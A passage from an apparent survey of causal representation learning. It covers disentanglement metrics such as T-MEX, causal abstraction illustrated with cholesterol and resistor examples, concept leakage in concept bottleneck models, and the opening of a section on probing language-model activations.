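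The formula gives a chance score of about 0.13 for 64 coordinates and 500 samples, a plausible size for a benchmark. For the light tunnel, with five coordinates and 6,000 test images, it gives 0.02, so the contrastive method's 0.285 was probably not due to chance. The risk of a high score by chance is greater for language models, which have thousands of coordinates. Joshi and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a random representation of the same size alongside the actual score, and distrusting MCC when there are fewer than ten samples per coordinate.

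Extra coordinates can make these scores misleading even with plenty of data. An encoder might represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine it. MCC counts only one of them, so the score drops even though the representation has lost no information. In tests with increasing numbers of coordinates per variable, MCC for representations of this type fell from about 0.85 to 0.65. DCI had the opposite problem with linear mixtures, rising from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the researchers added mixed coordinates.

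Joshi and colleagues conclude that all three scores are reliable when there are enough samples, the variables are independent, and there are as many coordinates as variables. Causal variables are seldom independent, since one usually affects another. Because the researchers constructed their representations instead of training them, their results don't show how many published scores are wrong.

A low count of graph errors doesn't show that a representation has separated the causal variables either. Yao and colleagues obtained a perfect graph from a mixed representation, much as the blend H := cT + U_G allowed the correct arrow for almost every value of c.

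### Testing what each coordinate contains

Yao and colleagues propose a score that takes account of the causal links between variables. Their Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX, treats each learned coordinate as a measuring instrument and asks whether it responds to anything it shouldn't. It works as follows:

1. Write down which true variables each coordinate should measure, according to the theorem or the task.
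2. For each coordinate and each true variable, test whether the two are still related once all the other true variables are known.
3. Count the cases in which the test disagrees with the list. A score of 0 means there are none.

A coordinate that holds only the bar's temperature passes because, although it is correlated with the glow, it does not vary with the glow among bars of the same temperature. Sensor 1's reading fails because, among bars of the same temperature, it is higher for the brighter ones. Sensor 2's reading passes. With enough data, the raw readings would therefore have a T-MEX of about 1, and the failed test would identify the correct sensor.

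The tests are sometimes wrong, so even a perfect representation won't always score 0. If two of the relations should be absent, each test has a 5% false alarm rate, and no real relation is missed, the expected score is up to 0.1.

Yao and colleagues tried this on simulated data with three hidden variables, where a coordinate was supposed to measure only Z₁. They wanted to use it to adjust for Z₁ when estimating the effect of one observed variable on another. They compared a fully trained model, one they had stopped too early, and one they had deliberately spoiled by mixing the other two variables into the fully trained model's output:

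| Model | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Stopped early | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Spoiled | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Someone looking for a high R² for Z₁ and low values for the others might prefer the spoiled model. T-MEX detected both unwanted variables in the spoiled model every time, and gave the fully trained model almost exactly the score expected from false alarms alone. Models with higher T-MEX scores also gave more biased estimates of the effect.

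The next test of T-MEX used 2,400 models trained on the ant videos. It checked whether a model's output for grooming still depended on the treatment after accounting for whether the ants were really grooming. A classifier that responded to some visible trace of the treatment could be accurate on most frames and still misjudge the treatment's effect. Among models that were more than 80% accurate, those with a T-MEX of 0 had significantly less bias on average than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). The exact p-value is hard to interpret because the models were trained on the same videos and so were not independent, but the result supports using T-MEX as a check in addition to accuracy.

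T-MEX's result depends on which statistical test one chooses, and a weak test may miss real mixing. The score also counts failures without measuring their size, so with enough data a trace of glow in the temperature coordinate affects it as much as a large amount. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX, like the other scores, can mislead when a representation omits variables or has too many coordinates, and that it was unusable with very small samples.

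It also needs the true values of the variables for at least some of the data. People can supply these for grooming by watching the videos, but they can't label a variable that nobody has identified yet.

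## How fine or coarse should causal variables be?

One system can have several correct causal descriptions, some finer than others, so a learner's variables may differ from the researchers' list and still be correct. The scores in the light tunnel and elsewhere don't account for this, because they compare a representation with a single list of true variables.

### One circuit, two lists

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor, a part that limits the current in an electrical circuit. Instruments can measure the temperature T around it, its resistance R, the current I through it and the voltage V across it. Two laws connect these quantities:

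R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))
V = I × R

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is how strongly the resistance responds to temperature. Anyone who knows T and I can calculate R and V, so the circuit has four variables but only two degrees of freedom.

Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 70 °C the resistance is 120 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes gives a voltage of 12 volts. Someone who records 70 °C and 0.1 amperes has the same information as someone who records 120 ohms and 12 volts. Joshi and colleagues consider it equally valid to list all four variables or only temperature (T) and current (I). But the usual scores can't be used to tell a learner that left out redundant variables from one that lost information.

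The direction of the causal arrow between a resistor's voltage and its current depends on the rest of the circuit, although the resistor obeys the same laws in each case. If a power supply holds the current at 0.1 amperes, warming the resistor from 20 to 70 °C raises the voltage from 10 to 12 volts, so the voltage is an effect. If a battery holds the voltage at 10 volts instead, the same warming lowers the current to 0.083 amperes, and the voltage is one of the causes of the current.

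Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables are used to describe the system. The paper considers two particles on a line. If the variables are the particles' positions, changing particle 1's position alone means pushing particle 1 and leaving particle 2 where it is. If the variables are particle 1's position and the gap between the particles, changing particle 1's position alone means moving both particles together, because otherwise the gap would change too.

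### Total cholesterol

The two lists for the resistor contain the same information. A coarser list may leave out something that matters, as happened with cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes trials that used diets to change patients' total blood cholesterol. Some found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In the account the paper uses, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it.

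To see the problem in numbers, suppose a person's risk score is

risk := 0.02 × LDL − 0.03 × HDL + U

where U is noise with mean 0. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 20 units through LDL alone raises the score by 0.4. A diet that raises it by 20 through HDL alone lowers the score by 0.6, and one that adds 12 units of LDL and 8 of HDL leaves it unchanged. Total cholesterol is a familiar concept and easy to measure, but it is a poor causal variable here, because the effect of raising it depends on how one does so.

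Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such a change an ambiguous manipulation. In their invented population, LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. In this population, 48% of people have heart disease. Setting everyone's total to medium would raise this to 80% if LDL were the high one, or lower it to 10% if HDL were. A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the ambiguity, because its results would not show that another drug could produce the same total with the opposite effect.

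They then change the example so that heart disease depends only on the total. A medium total now gives a 30% chance of heart disease, whichever kind is high. But HDL also causes another disease, and the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on which kind is high. A coarse variable can therefore be adequate for one outcome but misleading for another.

Using total cholesterol as a variable can also produce the wrong causal graph. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, suppose that HDL causes disease 1, LDL causes disease 2, and researchers have data only on the two diseases and the total. HDL and LDL are independent, so the diseases are too. Among people with the same total, however, someone without disease 1 probably has less HDL and therefore more LDL, which makes disease 2 more likely. Two causes with a shared effect would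 produce the same pattern, so standard search methods return a graph in which the diseases cause total cholesterol.

The data can sometimes reveal this mistake. If the noise is not normally distributed, independent component analysis can recover the separate noise terms. Total cholesterol has no noise term of its own, because everything that changes it also affects one of the diseases. Casini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this pattern identifies a variable as ill-defined. They add that a variable is ill-defined only relative to a list of variables. For example, total cholesterol is not ill-defined when the only other variable in the list is how much dairy a person eats.

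### Intervening and translating

Rubenstein and colleagues use two maps to make exact the idea of a causal abstraction, a coarser model whose interventions match those of a finer one. The map τ translates each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one, for example by adding LDL and HDL and keeping the risk score as it is. The map ω translates each fine intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

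τ(P_fine under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i))

where P is the probability distribution over a model's states. On the left, we intervene in the fine model and then translate the outcome. On the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes that must end at the same place.

Total cholesterol fails this test. For a person with an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 50, one intervention sets the pair to 120 and 50, and another sets it to 100 and 70. Both translate to "set the total to 170". In the fine model, the average risk score is 0.9 after the first intervention and −0.1 after the second. The coarse model has only one distribution for a total of 170, so no equation for risk can match both.

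Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging a group of causes works in a linear model if each cause has the same summed effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL would meet this condition if both had an effect of 0.02, but not if their effects were 0.02 and −0.03.

The result also depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose the only available diets set LDL to four times HDL. A total of 170 then always means 136 of LDL and 34 of HDL, with an average risk score of 1.7. The average score is 0.01 times the total for all these diets, so total cholesterol passes the test. It fails again if the allowed interventions include a drug that changes HDL alone.

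Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve the order of interventions, meaning that if one intervention adds to another in the fine model, their translations must be related the same way in the coarse model. Suppose everyone has an LDL of 100. Setting HDL to 50 then makes the total 150, and also setting LDL to 120 makes it 170. The second step adds to the first in the fine model but would contradict it in the coarse model, since the total can't be both 150 and 170.

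Beckers and Halpern find this definition too permissive. We can adapt one of their examples to a bar that is either hot or cold and either bright or dark. In one model, heat causes brightness, and the only allowed interventions set the heat. In the other, heat and brightness are unrelated, and the only allowed interventions set both together, to "hot and bright" or "cold and dark". The outcomes always match, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though heating a bar makes it brighter only in the first.

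Their remedy is to derive ω from τ. Setting some fine variables leaves only certain fine states possible. We use τ to translate those states and check whether the results are exactly the coarse states that would remain after setting some coarse variables. If so, the intervention translates to setting those coarse variables. If not, it has no translation and we exclude it. In the bar example, τ leaves heat and brightness as they are, so "set the heat" can only translate to "set the heat", and the two models no longer match.

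In a *strong* abstraction, every intervention on the coarse variables must also have a counterpart in the fine model. Beckers and Halpern show how this can fail using a 100 × 100 grid of black or white pixels, where the coarse variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and you can't set one freely while holding the other fixed. The resistor's four quantities have the same problem.

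*Constructive* abstraction is stricter still. It sorts the fine variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from its own group. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most useful in practice.

### Abstractions that lose information

A coarse model of real data often fails to match the fine-grained model exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows the two models to differ by a measured amount. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, instead redefine a coarse intervention as a random choice among the fine interventions that match it.

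Their example has two companies that sell three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% of the time under plan 2. "Give the customer a cheap plan" is therefore as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol". Xia and Bareinboim weight the cheap plans by how often each company sells them. The more reputable company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so the chance of a successful claim is

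(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.74

The other company sells the plans in the opposite proportions, so its figure is 0.26.

This makes the coarse graph more complicated. In the fine model, the company affects claims only through the plan. In the coarse model, claims still depend on the company even among customers with "cheap" plans, so the graph needs an arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting graph captures all the constraints on the coarse variables. Researchers can then apply ordinary causal inference methods to it to find out which coarse effects the data determine.

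The answers are well defined, but they are averages that depend on how the intervention is carried out. If we apply the same weighting to Spirtes and Scheines' original population, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 61% chance of heart disease. That figure is correct if the intervention produces either high LDL or high HDL, in the proportions already found among people with medium total cholesterol. With a drug that raises HDL and keeps LDL low, the chance would be 10%.

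### Which abstractions can a learner find?

The discussion so far has assumed that the fine model is known. In causal representation learning, the learner has to find the coarse variables from data, and the available interventions may limit how fine those variables can be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh that uses pairs of observations from before and after unknown interventions. The method identifies which hidden variables these interventions can't distinguish and merges them into one coarser variable. Brehmer and colleagues needed interventions on each variable separately, but this method accepts interventions on groups and returns a coarser model when the interventions aren't varied enough to separate all the variables. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives further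 identifiability results for both the graph and the mechanisms of a high-level model.

Zaghw and colleagues study learners that recover only blocks of coordinates, with the coordinates inside each block mixed in an unknown way. They assume that each block determines one coarse variable in a constructive abstraction, and prove that the abstraction still holds despite this mixing, as long as interventions set whole blocks and we know which block belongs to which coarse variable. The guarantee does not extend to mixing between blocks, which always breaks at least one abstraction.

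For example, suppose a learner describes the bar, which is either hot or cold and either sooty or clean, but replaces the variable "sooty" with "hot or sooty but not both". To make the bar clean, we must now set the new variable to 1 if the bar is hot and to 0 if it is cold, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. We also need both learned variables to work out whether the bar is sooty.

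Zaghw and colleagues also tested this on simulated data, using auto-encoders with two blocks each. They edited a block in one model to change a coarse variable, then transferred the edit to four separately trained models. The edited outputs had a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the models reconstructed their inputs. However, six of the ten models trained for this test reconstructed the data too poorly to be included. They also used labelled examples to match the blocks to the coarse variables, and their theorem takes the abstraction as given.

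### Do interventions or purposes set the level?

Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. One could choose according to which interventions people can make. Two quantities should then be separate variables if somebody can change them separately and the effects differ, and otherwise they can be merged. On this view, the right level depends only on the system and the available tools, so two laboratories with the same equipment should agree on it. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh's result fits this view, because the interventions determine which variables the learner merges.

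The alternative is to choose the level of detail to suit the user's purpose. Like Schölkopf and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues think the appropriate level depends on the task, and they add that nobody can determine it from the representation alone. Beckers and Halpern say that which differences are "inessential" depends partly on who is judging.

Under both views, a doctor who wants to prevent heart disease and can change LDL and HDL separately should treat them as two variables. The views differ for a patient choosing between two diets that both set LDL to four times HDL. If a drug exists that changes HDL alone, the first view still requires two variables. Under the second view, the total is enough to compare the diets, because the patient is not considering the drug.

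They also disagree when the user needs a distinction that no intervention can make. Astronomers can't heat or enlarge a star, so a rule based on practical interventions gives them no reason to separate its temperature from its size. But they need both to explain why one star is brighter than another.

On the first view, the right variables depend on which interventions count. If an intervention only has to be possible in principle, the variables become far too fine. Somebody could in principle rearrange the atoms in the metal bar without changing its temperature, and some arrangements would make it glow differently, so temperature would fail the exact test. If only practical interventions count, the right variables change whenever somebody invents a new drug. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) considers only interventions that are "scientifically meaningful or practically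 feasible", which combines the two views, since what is meaningful depends on what the scientist wants to know.

The list of possible interventions also depends on convention. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that successful experiments often rely on unstated conventions about which actions count as which interventions. Two laboratories with the same equipment but different conventions could disagree about how fine or coarse the causal variables should be.

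A user can choose which outcomes matter and which actions to consider, but whether a coarse variable predicts those outcomes under those actions is a question of fact. Total cholesterol is not a reliable guide to diets that change LDL and HDL in different proportions, even if the user wants a simple number. In Spirtes and Scheines' second example, a heart specialist could safely use total cholesterol, but a specialist in the disease that HDL causes could not, even if both prescribed the same drugs.

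## When does a representation match the concepts of a particular reader?

The coordinates a learner produces come without names, unlike total cholesterol, which doctors already have a name for. Even if each coordinate tracks one real causal variable, the person reading an explanation may not think in terms of those variables. Marconato and colleagues treat this as a problem of communication between a machine and one specific person, and use causal models to work out when that communication can succeed.

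### Three sets of variables

The machine's representation is distinct from two other sets of variables, the generative factors and a person's concepts. The generative factors are whatever in the world produces an observation, such as a photograph. A person's concepts are the properties that the person recognises in the photograph and can name.

A person's concepts can leave out real causes. A colour-blind observer may be unable to distinguish certain wavelengths of light that help to produce an image. Concepts can also pick out things that aren't causes. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by redness, which in Marconato and colleagues' account does not cause the apple's appearance. A learner that recovered those processes perfectly would have the true variables, but most shoppers could not understand its explanations. The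 concepts people need also differ, as a doctor may need "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients.

The blacksmith's "cherry red" does not match temperature for a simpler reason. Steel heated from 800 to 900 °C enters and then leaves the cherry-red range, while its temperature rises throughout.

The theorems about interventions and views compare the machine's representation with the generative factors. But an explanation works only if the coordinates it mentions match the reader's concepts. They should also describe the model correctly, which is a separate requirement because a method that extracts concepts from a trained network may find ones that the reader understands but the network doesn't use.

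### Turning a knob

Marconato and colleagues imagine giving a person one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's coordinates. The person turns a knob, sees which coordinate moves, and gives that coordinate the knob's name. They call this *name transfer*. On the metal bar with the sleeve and lamp fitted, the heater and the lamp are two such knobs. Suppose the display shows the two raw sensor readings. Turning up the lamp raises both, while turning up the heater raises only sensor 1's. The person can call sensor 2's reading "glow", but neither name fits sensor 1's reading because it responds to both knobs.

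People usually collect labelled examples and look for the coordinate that best matches each label. This can match a label to the wrong coordinate when concepts are correlated, as temperature and glow are in the undisturbed bar. Someone using this method might well call sensor 1's reading "temperature".

A representation has concept alignment if every coordinate shown to the person has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ)

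Here π(j) is the one concept that coordinate j stands for, H_π(j) is the value of that concept, and Nⱼ is noise. The function μⱼ must be monotonic on average, so its average value always rises or always falls as the concept's value rises. Two coordinates may stand for the same concept, because the person can trace both back to it.

Marconato and colleagues prove that responding to only one concept is equivalent to disentanglement. The following made-up coordinate shows why they also require monotonicity:

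| Temperature of the bar | 600 °C | 650 °C | 700 °C | 750 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned coordinate | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

This coordinate is disentangled because it responds only to temperature. But a person turning up the heater would see it fall, rise and fall again, and could not predict its value at 800 °C. An alarm set to go off whenever the coordinate exceeded 2.5 would go off at 600 and 700 °C but not at 650 or 750 °C, so "the temperature was too high" would be a misleading explanation of the alarm.

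Some of the earlier theorems rule out this kind of scrambling. If a learner recovers a continuous variable up to a smooth reversible function, that function must always rise or always fall. Monotonicity can fail when the learner recovers only the square of a variable, or when a variable has several discrete values that the learner can put in any order.

Alignment can also hold between blocks of coordinates. A person may describe an object's position by how far across and how far up it is, while the machine uses a distance and an angle. The person can still name the block "position" if they can follow how its coordinates change. A block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to follow. Which mixtures people can follow is a psychological question, which Marconato and colleagues suggest answering with user studies.

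### When one concept causes another

Their example of causally related concepts is also a piece of heated metal, whose temperature affects its colour. The machine has one coordinate for temperature in Celsius, one for temperature in Fahrenheit and one for colour. Heating the metal from 600 to 650 °C raises the Celsius coordinate by 50 and the Fahrenheit coordinate by 90, and also changes the colour coordinate. Changing only the colour leaves both temperature coordinates unchanged. The person can therefore name the Celsius and Fahrenheit coordinates together as "temperature". If somebody holds the colour fixed, heating the metal no longer affects the colour coordinate.

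In these tests, the person acts on the metal and then reads the machine's coordinates. They may also want to edit a coordinate, for instance to see what the machine predicts for a hotter bar. The result depends on the machine's own causal model of how changing one coordinate affects the others. Marconato and colleagues show that this model can be wrong even when every coordinate is aligned.

Suppose the machine's two coordinates give exactly the temperature and glow of the polished bar, which are 2 and 4.5. Heating the bar to 3 raises its glow to 6.5, and the coordinates change to match. But if the machine's causal model has no arrow from "temperature" to "glow", a person who edits "temperature" from 2 to 3 will see "glow" stay at 4.5. The machine's model is then not a causal abstraction of the person's, because heating the bar and editing the machine give different results. Comparing the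 coordinates with real bars would not reveal this, because the coordinates are correct for every bar.

The same thing happens in a *concept bottleneck model*, a common design that makes each prediction in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns an input x into a list of concept predictions ĉ, each usually between 0 and 1. The predictor f, often a weighted sum, turns these into a label ŷ. A person can overrule any concept prediction and see how the label changes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a model that misses a bird's striped chest and names the wrong species. Switching on "striped chest" corrects the label.

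In this design, editing one concept leaves the others unchanged. That is reasonable when a person corrects a mistake, because the bird itself has not changed. But it gives the wrong answer when someone asks what would happen if something changed, such as whether a higher salary would also raise a loan applicant's savings.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a coordinate predicts its concept correctly but also contains information about something else. Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that must classify cats and dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur", which don't distinguish them. Suppose it outputs 0.93 for the tails of cats and 0.97 for the tails of dogs. Both numbers round to 1, so its concept predictions are correct. But the final predictor can use the difference to identify the dogs, so "It is a dog because it has a tail" would be a bad explanation.

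The main example uses images of a white shape, called a sprite, on a black background. An encoder learns to predict the sprite's shape and size from labelled images in which the sprite is always in the centre. A new classifier then receives the frozen encoder's "shape" and "size" coordinates for sprites that have been moved, and must predict whether each sprite is closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. If it does better than chance, the coordinates must contain information about position. Training only on centred sprites does not penalise the encoder for letting position affect these coordinates.

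Marconato and colleagues define the leakage Λ as the improvement in the best possible average log-likelihood of the label when a classifier can use the concept coordinates. They prove that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G₋; Y)

Here I is mutual information, M is the concept coordinates, Y is the label, and G₋ is the set of factors that determine the label (in this case, the sprite's position). The test images must vary position independently of shape and size, because otherwise a sprite's true size might help predict its corner. If the encoder is deterministic, Λ equals I(M; Y). For example, if both corners are equally likely and the coordinates always justify 75% confidence in one of them, the leakage is 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

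They also conclude that if Λ is zero, the coordinates contain no information about position. This doesn't follow, because they apply the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction, a mistake the journal version repeats. The coordinates can be informative about the label only through position, so the correct inequality is I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G₋). Zero leakage therefore shows only that the coordinates contain no information about this label.

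For example, suppose that sprites are spread evenly over a square image, and the "size" coordinate also records how far each sprite lies to one side or the other of the diagonal from bottom left to top right. This doesn't help predict which of those two corners is closer, so the leakage for that label is zero. But it perfectly predicts whether the sprite is closer to the top left or the bottom right. Zero leakage for one label therefore doesn't show that the coordinates contain no information about position. If they do contain none, leakage is zero for every label that depends only on position.

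In a concept bottleneck model, the true concepts normally help to predict the label, so a measure of leakage has to subtract their contribution. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the concepts-task leakage of concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the model's prediction of it, and H(y) is the entropy of the label. Suppose the label is 1 whenever at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The first concept then provides 38% of the information needed to determine the label. A coordinate that was named after this concept but copied the label would provide all of it, so its score would be 0.62. In an experiment with a label of this kind, Parisini and colleagues found that when training gave little weight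 to the concepts, the values of the first concept's coordinate were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

Accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model's concept predictions carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both with 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the label. They then replaced the concept predictions with the true values. One model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, but the other did 67 percentage points worse. Its predictions were already on the correct side of 0.5, so replacing them only rounded them to 0 or 1. The final predictor must have been using the information that rounding removed.

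Leakage was higher when training gave the concepts too little weight or the final predictor was too simple for the task. It was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts the task required. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, training may hide information about the spread in "tumour grade". A clinician who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

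Training the two steps separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 can prevent leakage, but it can also reduce accuracy. After Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from a dataset of bird photographs, a predictor that used the true values of the rest identified the species 84% of the time, compared with 100% when it had all of them. *Concept embedding models* instead represent each concept with vectors, which can hold more information about the label. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which such models were about as accurate with 90% of the bird concepts removed as with all of them, so their predictions can't have depended much on the named concepts.

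*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.10 for a concept embedding model, 0.11 for ProbCBM, and 0.002 for ECBM, with each design trained once. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low score doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead compares how well the predicted and true concepts predict the label, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label.

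Some researchers think leakage can be worth having. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the final predictor to the named concepts can make it substantially worse at its task. This is a good argument if the user only wants an accurate label, but it is less persuasive if they want to correct concepts, since each correction may also erase hidden information. Putting the extra information in separate, unnamed coordinates would avoid this, but Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may then rely on those coordinates and largely ignore the concepts.

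### Identifying only the chosen concepts

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to identify only the concepts that somebody has chosen, instead of recovering all the true causal variables. They assume each observation is x = f(z), where z is a list of hidden numbers and f is a differentiable function that loses no information. A simple concept, such as redness, is a weighted sum of these numbers, written ⟨a, z⟩.

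Nobody has to intervene. Instead, a person selects observations in which the concept seems to have a certain value b. If the original density is p(z), the density of the selected observations is proportional to

p(z) q(b − ⟨a, z⟩)

where q describes the errors in the person's judgement.

Suppose a smith sorts photographs of hot steel into one pile that looks cherry red and another that looks orange. Let c be the smith's colour scale, with cherry red at b₁ and orange at b₂, and let the errors be normal with variance σ². When we divide the density of one pile by that of the other, the camera and the original distribution p(z) cancel out, as they did when we compared two lamp settings. The logarithm of the ratio is

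(b₁ − b₂)c/σ² + constant

A classifier that gives the right odds for each photograph has therefore learned the smith's colour scale, apart from its units and zero point, but not necessarily the temperature or the glow.

Rajendran and colleagues' method generally needs n + 2 environments to identify n simple concepts, provided that the concepts are linearly independent and some further conditions hold. Most guarantees for recovering every hidden variable need as many environments as there are variables. With 1,000 hidden variables and three chosen concepts, the method therefore needs five environments instead of about 1,000. It recovers the values of the concepts up to order, scale and shift. The researchers also tested the theory on synthetic data, using a contrastive method.

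This approach suits a reader who wants explanations in their own terms, because it learns the scale they use when sorting, which may differ from the one they think they use. If the smith tends to put photographs of dark rooms in the cherry-red pile, the learned scale will include the brightness of the room. The method also doesn't reveal any causal arrows, because selecting photographs doesn't intervene on anything they show.

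### What labels cost, and whose they are

Someone still has to sort the photographs or label the concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider a machine whose representation is a scrambled but reversible function of a person's yes-or-no concepts. Learning to translate between the representation and ℓ concepts could take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, or about a million for 20 concepts. If the representation is already aligned with the concepts, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once is enough to find its coordinate.

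Supervising concepts can require many labels in practice. Bogani and colleagues used 28,470 concept labels to train a model to recognise six visual features of birds, but only 51 labelled birds to train the final predictor. For a similar model for emails, they used 6,384 concept labels and 551 labelled emails.

The bird labels came from CUB, a widely used public dataset that assigns concepts to whole species rather than individual photographs. A bird photographed from behind may therefore have the label "striped breast". For their experiment, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that showed all six features and checked the labels by hand.

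Labels from other people may also fail to match what a particular reader means. Marconato and colleagues note that crowd workers lack the expertise to label medical images, and that labels from online sources or language models may omit concepts or mix several meanings. They suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the reader. Asking the reader about only the concepts that match worst could save effort, but how to find those concepts without a full set of labels remains unsolved.

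Readers may not agree with one another either. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite a study in which people identified widely varying concepts, and a model performed worse with those concepts than with concepts identified by a model. Marconato and colleagues reply that people often communicate successfully even when they disagree somewhat about what words mean, and that only the concepts used in an explanation have to match. For example, if a model classifies apples by ripeness, its concept of red has to match the reader's, but its concept of blue doesn't.

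### Do concepts help people make decisions?

Furby and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models with 12 dermatology experts, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and 104 lay people, who played blackjack. Concept explanations led people to agree with the model more often, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. With only 13 people in each blackjack group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Agreement is not always desirable, since the dermatology model was right about only 70% of the photographs. The experts made 93 changes to that model's concepts, and 14 of them changed its diagnosis.

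Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies, with 705 participants in total. In one, people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". The model was right about 80% of the items each person saw. Participants' average accuracy depended on how much help they had:

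| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the model's concepts did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy compared with seeing only its label. But it helped when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

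About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They were right about 88% of the birds for which they had edited a concept and 79% of the others. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and editing was not associated with higher accuracy.

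When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, accuracy with editable sparrow concepts rose to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence that editing helps, because people who choose to edit may be more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion did not improve accuracy with emails, but careful people might have more of an advantage with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

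Bogani and colleagues recommend concepts that are objective and easy to understand. Anyone can see whether a sparrow's chest is striped, but people may disagree about whether an email creates time pressure. Editing would plausibly help more when the model and the user mean the same thing by a concept. However, the two studies also differed in how familiar the task was, so we can't conclude from them that clearer concepts made the difference. A better test would keep the task and model accuracy the same and vary only how closely the model's concepts matched the participants'.

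## Can features inside language models be read as causal variables?

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts before they train it. Developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) without choosing its concepts, so researchers look for concepts in the trained network. They study its activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to a prediction. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each layer computes 2,304 activations for every token.

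Researchers can read every activation in a language model without noise, set any of them to any value, and run the same input again. But they don't know which combinations of activations to treat as causal variables. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers who change one don't know what effect that has on the underlying variables.

Whether a combination of activations represents a property of the text, such as its tense, is a separate question from whether the network uses that combination as a variable. If it does, changing the combination has the effects that a change of tense should have.

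### Probes, autoencoders and interchanges

Researchers train a linear probe on labelled examples to predict a concept from a weighted sum of a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the concept in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list of features z, then rebuilds x from them:

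z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

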